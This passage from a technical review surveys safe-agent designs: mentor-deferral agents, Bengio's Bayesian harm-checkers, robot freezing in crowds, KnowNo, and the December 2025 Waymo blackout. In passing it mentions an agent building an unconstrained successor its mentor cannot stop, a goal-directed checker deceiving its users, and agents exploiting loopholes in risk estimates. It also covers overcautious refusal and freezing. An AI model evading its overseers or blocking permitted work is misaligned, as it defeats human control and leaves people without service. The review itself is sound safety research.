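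This agent doesn't need a posterior over models of the world and never observes how safe its actions were, but it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with leaving the mentor in charge throughout, then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how these rates change with n but doesn't predict actual numbers.

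| Features | Requests in a million steps | Extra chance of catastrophe over a million steps | Steps until 10% of steps are requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁴² |

Each added feature makes similar situations rarer, so with ten features the agent would spend most of its first million steps asking.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that never resets. Both the total loss of reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who acts alone from the same starting state, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't count as a success. This comparison is stricter than the one in the Golden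 Handcuffs theorem. However, the average loss per step shrinks very slowly when there are many features.

### The rules compared

In the table, T is the number of steps.

| | Asks when | Main assumptions | Growth in requests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Predicted value is −1 or lower, and at random | True environment in the prior, safe mentors | T^(2/3) ln T | Approaches the best mentor, and is never first to cause a simple event |
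| Kosoy | The advisor might never take the action | Finite hypotheses and states, advisor never makes a fatal error | Fourth root of the horizon | Approaches the best possible reward |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | Top models of the mentor disagree | Mentor's policy is on the list | At most about T^(2/3) | Comes to act like the mentor |
| Cohen and colleagues | The KL limit permits no action | Mentor's policy is on the list | No proven rate | Never does what the mentor never would |
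| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | No similar situation has the same answer | Learnable policy class, answers carry over | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Avoids catastrophe about as well as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues | The situation is unfamiliar | As in the row above | Slower than T | Approaches the mentor's total reward |

Requests for help grow most slowly under Kosoy's rule, which also has the most ambitious performance guarantee, but it depends on a short list of hypotheses and an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake. Plaut and his co-authors don't require a short list, but their agents ask far more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator needs almost no assumptions about the environment because it only has to predict its mentor. The Golden Handcuffs agent has to learn about its environment, and its theorems require that the true environment is in its prior and never gives a negative reward.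 That prior can cover every computable environment, but then no computer can run the agent exactly.

### Why an agent may never stop asking

Cohen and colleagues prove that in any environment, simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The simplest one still to come gets more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An agent with a fixed standard of novelty eventually stops asking for help. There are only about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer, so the events they can recognise can produce at most about two million first occurrences. The number of safety handovers has a limit that grows with L for the same reason. But no general formula can predict when the last first occurrence will happen. An agent that kept raising its standard to count ever more complicated events as new might never stop asking.

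An agent also never stops asking for help if its threshold for asking never relaxes. An agent that asks at random on 1 per cent of steps makes 10,000 requests in every million steps, however much it has learned, which is why Golden Handcuffs lowers η over time. The same happens if an agent asks whenever any hypothesis with positive probability implies that an action is unsafe. Suppose the only hypothesis that implies this is wrong, and each observation halves its odds. Those odds never reach zero, so the agent keeps asking.

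Kosoy avoids this by discarding any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. From even odds, the wrong hypothesis drops below 0.001 after 10 observations and below 0.000001 after 20. Bad luck can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis. With 20 equally likely hypotheses, the chance of this is at most 2 per cent at the first threshold and 0.002 per cent at the second. In this example, the agent cuts the risk to a thousandth by making twice as many observations. But this works only if observations lower the probability of the wrong hypothesis, and ordinary experience never does that to a pessimistic copy.

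An agent may also keep asking because the answers don't generalise. If it describes its situation with 40 yes-or-no features and treats every combination separately, it could need about a trillion answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the assumption about similar situations isn't enough to prevent this. Unless the agent also knows something about the mentor's policy, any rule for asking whose rate of requests falls to zero leads almost surely to catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

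The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. For example, a task might have 10,000 sections and a million steps, with each wrong action adding an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the answer in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of the rest. Its chance of getting through all million steps safely is about one in 77,000. Asking 10,000 times could solve this problem, but a longer task could have more sections.

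Suppose the agent knows that the mentor's policy has a simple form, such as taking one action in situations below some threshold and another in situations above it. The agent then needs to ask only when a situation falls between the highest one it knows is below the threshold and the lowest one it knows is above it. If situations arrive at random and the threshold is near the middle, the agent asks about 27 times in a million steps and never makes a mistake.

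### Slow, costly and mistaken mentors

The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the next step. If a person needs 30 seconds, the designer has to slow the agent down or find something harmless for it to do while it waits, and at the dam there may be no harmless option. The frequency and timing of interruptions also matter. Near step 10⁶, a Golden Handcuffs mentor works in blocks of about 230 steps, roughly three times in every 1,000 steps, but each safety handover lasts only one step and could come at any moment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a remedy from Hoque and others (2021), whose agent starts asking for help when its estimated error passes one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The agent made more requests in total but caused fewer separate interruptions.

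None of the performance guarantees deducts anything for requests for help. Suppose we deduct 0.1 from the reward for each step the mentor takes. If the mentor acts 70 per cent of the time, the average deduction is 0.07 per step, which would outweigh an improvement in average reward from 0.75 to 0.80. The agent may also have to ask more often if its mentor seldom acts well. Under Kosoy's rule with two actions, an advisor who takes the best action only 1 per cent of the time can require about 11 times as many delegations as one who takes it half the time.

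A mentor's mistakes weaken different agents' guarantees in different ways. Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare the agent with its mentor, so the agent's guarantee is no better than the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through a million steps is only 37 per cent. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive to mistakes because it treats any action that its advisor has taken as safe in that state. After a single mistake, it discards every hypothesis under which that action is unsafe.

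Having several mentors can help Golden Handcuffs perform better, because the theorem compares it with the best of them. But the safety guarantee lasts only until any one of them causes the event, so the most reckless mentor limits it. The agent also learns more slowly from each mentor when it has more to choose from. With ten equally likely mentors instead of one, the main term in the performance bound is 100 times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

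*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) recommends instead that the agent act freely and the mentor step in only to prevent risky actions, if the mentor can recognise them as they arise. This interferes less with a competent agent, but the mentor has to watch every step and recognise every danger, whereas a Golden Handcuffs mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. Saunders and others (2018) tried to reduce the human supervision needed by training an AI overseer on a person's interventions and then letting it take over blocking catastrophic actions.

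## How strict must a filter on harmful actions be?

A designer can have each action checked before the agent takes it, instead of making the agent itself cautious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate checker that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under a plausible but cautious theory. A theory is a model of how the data arise, together with its predictions about harm. Only the checker needs to be pessimistic, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent uses pessimism to plan. The checker also rejects an action outright instead of handing the decision to a mentor.

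Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, gives a reason for keeping the checker separate from the agent. Predicting whether an action will hurt people requires a good understanding of the world but no goals. If the checker were itself a powerful agent, it might deceive the people who rely on it.

The designer doesn't have to write down which outcomes count as harmful, but the checker needs data that carry information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work.

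### The committee of experts

Bengio and colleagues compare the checker's theories to a committee of experts. The experts' theories all fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. The checker can average the experts' predictions or use the highest one.

Suppose a checker blocks any action that it estimates has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing harm. Nine experts put the chance at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 60 per cent. A checker that averages the predictions gets 6.1 per cent and allows the action, which will probably cause harm if the tenth expert is right. A checker that uses the highest prediction blocks the action, and it never underestimates the danger as long as one of the experts is right.

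If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average of their predictions is the correct probability of harm. But the true chance of harm can be above the limit even when the average is below it. Requiring the highest prediction to be below the limit rules this out, but it also lets any single expert block an action. If each of 100 experts objects to a different 1 per cent of the possible actions, the filter blocks every action.

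Real theories aren't equally credible, so the checker must weigh their posteriors. Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations from a source that never changes. The checker finds the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm and uses its prediction. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any other theory with a higher product must predict more harm.

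The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. Early on, the true theory might have a posterior of 0.05 and predict a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a wrong theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 3 per cent chance. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 0.025 for the true theory and 0.027 for the wrong one, so the checker uses the wrong theory and allows the action.

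### A bound for data that are not independent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ largest value, over theories, of (posterior × predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

As in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. When this holds, multiplying the true theory's predicted harm by its posterior and dividing by this bound gives a number at least as large as the true chance of harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the checker calculates this number for every theory and uses the largest.

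Suppose δ is 0.05 and the true theory has a prior of 0.1, so the checker divides by their product, 0.005. A theory with a posterior of 0.01 that predicts certain harm then gives a bound of 2. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, and the checker blocks the action. The action can pass a 10 per cent limit only if that theory's posterior falls to 0.0005.

The bound is also very strict about small, well-estimated risks. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of almost 1 and predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. The bound is then 20 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent limit, so the checker blocks the action. More data won't help, because the checker still multiplies the prediction by 200. An action passes only if this theory predicts at most a 0.05 per cent chance of harm.

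The designer also has to choose a value for the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. A lower value is safer but makes the checker stricter. With a value of one in a million, the checker would block any action whose chance of harm, under a theory with a posterior near 1, is more than five in a billion.

### Keeping only the plausible theories

A tighter bound avoids the division. The checker ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest prediction of harm among the theories it has kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every step, so the highest prediction is a valid bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator uses the same rule to select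 its models of the mentor.

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.05, a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, and α just below 0.005. There are only two theories, one that predicts certain harm and the leading theory, which has the rest of the posterior.

| Posterior of the theory that predicts certain harm | Harm predicted by the leading theory | First bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
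| 0.004 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 |

Both checkers block the action in the first row. With a 10 per cent limit, the tighter bound allows it in every other row, while the first bound allows it only in the third. But the tighter bound also has a sharp threshold at α, similar to Cohen and Hutter's threshold at β.

A low α can also protect the process that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions are identical until the recording fails, so ordinary data can't separate them. After a failure, the records would fit the second theory better, even though the first describes what people care about. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both theories in the set until a failure occurs. If tampering with the records is a harm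 under the first theory, the checker can block the first attempt.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these filters on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random list of ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the checker starts by treating them as equally likely. A reward from one arm gives information about the others, because arms share features.

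If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers set the threshold at an estimate of the best arm's average reward across episodes, about 4.1. An arm explodes on about 16 per cent of pulls if its average reward is one point below the threshold, and on about 2 per cent if it is two points below.

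An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. Before each pull, the filter removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit, and if it removes them all, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied the limit up to 10 per cent.

| Filter | Estimate of harm | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
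| True theory | Prediction of the true theory, which a real checker wouldn't know | Near zero at low limits, frequent at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | Average prediction, weighted by posterior | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Highest prediction in a very small set | Frequent | Rises as the filter loosens, but starts to fall at a 10% limit |
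| Plausible set, middling α | Highest prediction in a larger set | Close to the average filter, sometimes higher | Close to the average filter, sometimes lower |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest prediction in a large set | Few | Low, even at higher limits |
| Highest product | Prediction of the theory with the highest posterior × harm | Few | Low |

When α is low, the agent earns little reward because many episodes end before its first pull. If α is below 1/1,024, the set starts with all 1,024 theories, including one under which every feature adds to the reward. At a 10 per cent limit, the filter then allows only arms with two features or fewer. By calculation from the set-up, about 57 per cent of episodes have no such arm and end immediately. The average filter allows arms with up to four features, and fewer than 1 per cent of episodes end before the first pull.

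Intermediate values of α performed better, but their guarantee is much weaker. The true theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At α = 0.1, the theorem provides no guarantee, and the filter would start with only ten of the 1,024 equally likely theories, chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

The average filter also had an advantage that a real checker may lack. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the checker used as its prior, so the average predictions were correct in the long run. Cautious filters are meant to help when the checker gives the true theory too little weight, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much reward a strict filter gives up than about how much protection it adds.

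In a second test, the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, and neither the filter nor an explosion could stop it. The researchers counted how often the highest prediction in the set was at least the true chance of harm. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, a filter with a large α usually underestimated that chance. The high overall success rate came from the safer arms, so a designer should check a filter's estimates for dangerous actions separately.

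An earlier version of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* set the explosion threshold in each episode at the best arm's actual average, so pulling that arm caused an explosion half the time. In that version, a loose filter reduced reward as well as safety, because the bandit exploded before the agent could earn much. In the later version, loosening the filter raised reward up to a point. The reward lost by using a strict filter therefore depends partly on how dangerous the best actions are.

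The experiment also shows how quickly small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every pull had a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 pulls would be about 93 per cent. To keep that chance to 10 per cent, each pull could have at most a 0.42 per cent chance of an explosion.

### Overcaution and approximate posteriors

Bengio and colleagues list overcautious rejection as their first open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic copies do. Bengio and colleagues ask whether it is possible to limit how much this hampers the agent, and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Without such demonstrations, the checker would be in the learning trap.

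Computing the posteriors is also a problem. The experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* used toy settings where Bayesian calculations can be exact. For larger problems, Bengio and his colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate posteriors quickly. Finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior, and the checker would have to search for a cautious theory every time the agent proposed an action. A complete theory of the data may also be too large to use, so they hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations.

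Small errors in estimating posteriors could change the checker's decision. In the two-theory example, overestimating a posterior of 0.004 as 0.01 would block a harmless action. An underestimate would remove a theory that should have blocked a dangerous action. Bengio and colleagues also worry that the agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates, much as a language model can exploit errors in its reward model.

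All the bounds also assume that the true theory has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without this assumption, using a fair coin and a checker whose only two theories are that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. The checker becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

### Filters proposed since 2025

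*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar filter based on Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict without having goals. This filter can also reject a question because its premise is too improbable. The probability of harm given a premise is undefined if the premise has zero probability, and the proposal treats caution as safer when the premise's probability is near zero. Rejecting improbable premises could block questions about unprecedented situations, where people may particularly need a warning.

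*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares the risk of harm from giving an output with the risk from withholding it. The filter converts each probability of harm p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the output if the log-odds for giving it exceed the log-odds for withholding it by more than a set amount. Withholding can trigger a safe fallback policy, but someone has to design that policy.

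Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining would help at the dam. Suppose opening the gates has a 30 per cent chance of causing a flood and leaving them shut has a 60 per cent chance. A fixed limit of 10 per cent would block the opening and leave the town in greater danger, but the new filter would allow it. The new filter can still be too strict when both risks are tiny. If acting has a one in 10,000 chance of harm and abstaining has a one in a million chance, the odds differ by a factor of 100, so a filter that allows a factor of 20 would block the action.

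The 2026 filter relies on a trained Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over explanations rather than using the most cautious one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove, under assumptions about training, that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by too little data. In the committee example, even a perfect estimate of the average would be 6.1 per cent, so the filter could still approve an action that the one correct expert considers dangerous.

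## What happens when robots and driverless cars act on the worst case?

A robot moving through a crowd has to predict where people will be a few seconds from now. If it avoids every place where someone might be, it can find no way through and either stop or make a needless detour, even though people walk through the same crowd easily. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem.

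### How a robot freezes

Many robots predict a pedestrian's path by assuming a constant velocity with small random changes. Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that such a prediction becomes more uncertain at every step without new observations.

Suppose two people walk towards a robot, 2 metres apart, and the robot's estimate of each person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. To be 95 per cent sure of avoiding one of them, the robot must leave about 0.6 metres on either side of the person's expected position after one second, and 2.9 metres after five. The two strips it must avoid meet after 1.7 seconds, which closes the gap between the people, and in a crowd such strips soon cover the whole room.

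*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion," in which cautious predictions for separate people combine to block every route. The planner acts as if everyone might step into its path at once, much as a rectangular adversary makes every state as bad as possible at once.

### Why better predictions weren't enough

Some researchers tried to reduce the robot's uncertainty about where people will go by building more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others capped the uncertainty at the level of the sensor's error, since the robot would replan as soon as it had new observations. Trautman found that limiting uncertainty can work in a sparse crowd, but in a dense one the robot can freeze even if it knows each person's future path exactly.

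Suppose two people walk side by side with 0.4 metres between them, and the robot is 0.5 metres wide. A planner that wrongly assumes they will walk the same way whatever the robot does finds no way through. But if each person would move 10 centimetres aside for the robot, the gap would widen to 0.6 metres and the robot would fit.

Trautman's solution, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. The predicted paths bend around each other, like those of people making room for one another in a corridor. A "multiple goal" version also accounts for people heading to particular places, such as a pizza bar.

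He tested the method over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the multiple-goal version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted individuals well but ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the multiple-goal version, and about twice as often as the basic version. A simpler planner that reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

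Ignoring cooperation therefore made the robot less safe as well as less useful. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The study took place in one dining hall. Overhead cameras tracked the pedestrians, so a robot that relied on its own sensors might do worse.

Later work accepted this diagnosis and looked for more efficient or more complete solutions. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) tries to reduce the computation needed for joint prediction. The 2018 paper adds that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself, so a robot that keeps moving may still get lost.

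A cooperative planner is less cautious because it assumes people will make way. If someone is looking at a phone and doesn't move, the robot has to detect this in time and change course. The cooperative assumption is more accurate than the pessimistic one it replaces, but the robot now depends on it being right.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A robot can also avoid a bad guess by asking for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

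KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
2. Before deployment, the designers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. They record how much probability the model gave to the correct option, and use these figures to choose a cut-off.
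3. At work, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at or above the cut-off. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the designers want the correct option to be in the set 85 per cent of the time. They rank the 400 examples by the probability given to the correct option, from highest to lowest, and use the 341st probability as the cut-off. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its correct option is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85 per cent, of being in the set.

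That figure averages over all the sets of examples the designers might have collected. Ren and colleagues wanted 99 per cent confidence that the set they had was good enough, so they used a stricter cut-off. For an 85 per cent target, this means calibrating at about 89 per cent.

The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are badly wrong, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. But it holds only if new situations resemble the examples, people answer correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Every mistake also counts equally. If 5 per cent of tasks involved a metal bowl, a robot could microwave every one of those bowls and still meet an 85 per cent success target.

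### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given. The other put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a target. Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses its world models in much the same way. The researchers lowered Simple Set's target until its plans were correct as often as KnowNo's.

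| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food, Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

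With a target of 75 per cent, Simple Set asked for help on 87 per cent of the food-sorting steps, which Ren and colleagues call "grossly over-conservative". If the model gives its best option a probability of 70 per cent and the next one 10 per cent, Simple Set must include both options to get above 75 per cent, so it asks for help. KnowNo with a cut-off of 20 per cent keeps only the best option and acts without asking.

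With KnowNo, the kitchen robot still asked for help on 67 per cent of tasks. The help raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, so roughly 42 of every 67 questions made no difference to whether the plan was right. The robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, short of the 85 per cent target, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a correct plan.

The two targets come from different tasks, so the table doesn't show the effect of raising the target from 75 to 85 per cent. In simulation, the researchers varied the target from 75 to 99 per cent on the same tasks, and higher targets led to both more success and more requests for help.

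Most of these results used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. GPT-3.5, an older model biased towards certain answer letters, still produced correct plans for the kitchen tasks 87 per cent of the time, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86 per cent. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L reduced the average number of options from 2.22 to 1.86 without reducing the rate of requests. Newer models may need less help, but no model can infer from "put the yellow block next to the green bowl" which side the speaker means.

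### The San Francisco power cut

KnowNo's tests had one robot and a person ready to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of driverless taxis encountered traffic lights that had gone dark.

Waymo, the company that runs the taxis, designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff give advice but don't take control of the car.

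In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that a car that has requested confirmation waits until someone answers. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

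Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though some news reports treated the figure as the number of stranded cars. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figures don't show how often a dark signal stopped a car.

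In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

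### How much of the cause is the company's account?

Outside evidence confirms that the cars stopped. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo is the only source for the explanation that a backlog of confirmation requests held them there. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company repeated this explanation at a regulator's conference in January but withheld the number of stops. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long the blockages lasted, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

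The city's figures partly fit Waymo's account. Most of the reported incidents came between 6 and 8 pm, after requests had surged but also after Waymo had suspended its service, which suggests that clearing the streets was a problem in itself. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely.

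Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Unless requests there were already slow to get an answer, something other than the backlog must have made that car stop.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His judgement is compatible with Waymo's account, but he made it two days after the power cut, before the company published its figures.

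If Waymo's account is right, the power cut is evidence about deferral more than about worst-case prediction. The Waymo cars had a rule for crossing dark junctions and used it thousands of times, but some were waiting for permission. The cafeteria robot, by contrast, found no acceptable path because its model of people was wrong.

### When many cars ask at once

A rule for when a car should ask for help can work well for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 20 requests a minute. In normal traffic, each car asks once per hour of driving, so the team gets about 13 requests a minute. The table shows what happens if the cars ask more often and stand still until they get an answer. These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's.

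| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute before a queue forms | Eventual wait | Share of cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | Very short | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 10 minutes | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 20 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 30 minutes | 75% |

The queue stops growing only because waiting cars don't make new requests. Up to 20 requests a minute, the designer would see almost no sign of trouble, but above that rate the wait rises from seconds to many minutes. A threshold like this could explain why Waymo's cars coped for hours and then failed quickly, though the company hasn't published the request numbers that would confirm it.

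A support team can be smaller than the fleet it serves because cars usually need help at different times. A power cut gives them all a reason to ask at once. The theoretical limits on an agent's requests don't prevent such a surge, because they cover one agent's total over a long period, not how many agents ask in the same minute.

Waiting also becomes more harmful as more cars do it. One stationary car is a nuisance, but several can block a junction, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. Designers therefore need to check whether waiting is safe when hundreds of cars do it, not just one.

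### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This is a familiar kind of over-conservatism, in which a rule that suited an inexperienced system stays in force after the system has gained experience.

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said in March that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One message to the fleet can thus replace hundreds of requests caused by the same blackout. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic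 lights, so that staff can react sooner.

Cars may still have to queue for remote help in other emergencies. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars even if every operator was on duty. The company told the hearing that it could increase staffing during major incidents but gave no numbers. From July 2026, a state law requires companies that operate driverless cars to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. That would shorten calls like the 53-minute one, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer from a remote operator.

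KQED also mentions that, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED doesn't give the cause, so the incident can't count as a second example of a confirmation queue.

Waymo hasn't said how often its remote staff told a car not to cross a junction where the traffic lights were out. If staff almost always agreed with the car, the checks caused long delays for little protection, and removing the checks is an easy decision. If staff often stopped a dangerous crossing, the cars will need another safeguard in the next power cut.

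## Which decision rules protect at a lower cost?

A designer can make maximin less cautious by shrinking or reshaping the uncertainty set. The designer can also keep the set and change the rule, so that the agent gives some weight to how likely each model is or to how well an option does outside its worst case. The agent then gives up less return but loses part of maximin's protection, and which part depends on the rule.

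### One choice under six rules

In the act-or-wait problem, waiting earns 0.2, while acting earns 1 under model A (probability 0.99) and 0 under model B. The table shows both options' scores under six rules. The last column shows each rule's choice if acting under model B earns −100 instead of 0.

| Rule | Act | Wait | Choice | Choice if B pays −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.2 | Act | Wait |
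| Maximin | 0 | 0.2 | Wait | Wait |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Act | Wait |
| Percentile, 5% | 1 | 0.2 | Act | Act |
| Tail average, 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Act | Wait |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | Act | Wait |

Under minimax regret, the agent compares each option with the best option under the same model and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Acting falls short by 0.2 under model B, and waiting falls short by 0.8 under model A, so the agent acts. It switches to waiting if the payoff from acting under model B drops below −0.6. By acting, the agent gives up the guaranteed 0.2, but it never passes up a large gain to avoid a small loss. The rule still ignores probability, so if acting under model B has a payoff of −100, the agent waits even when model B has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and acting has an expected value of 0.9999.

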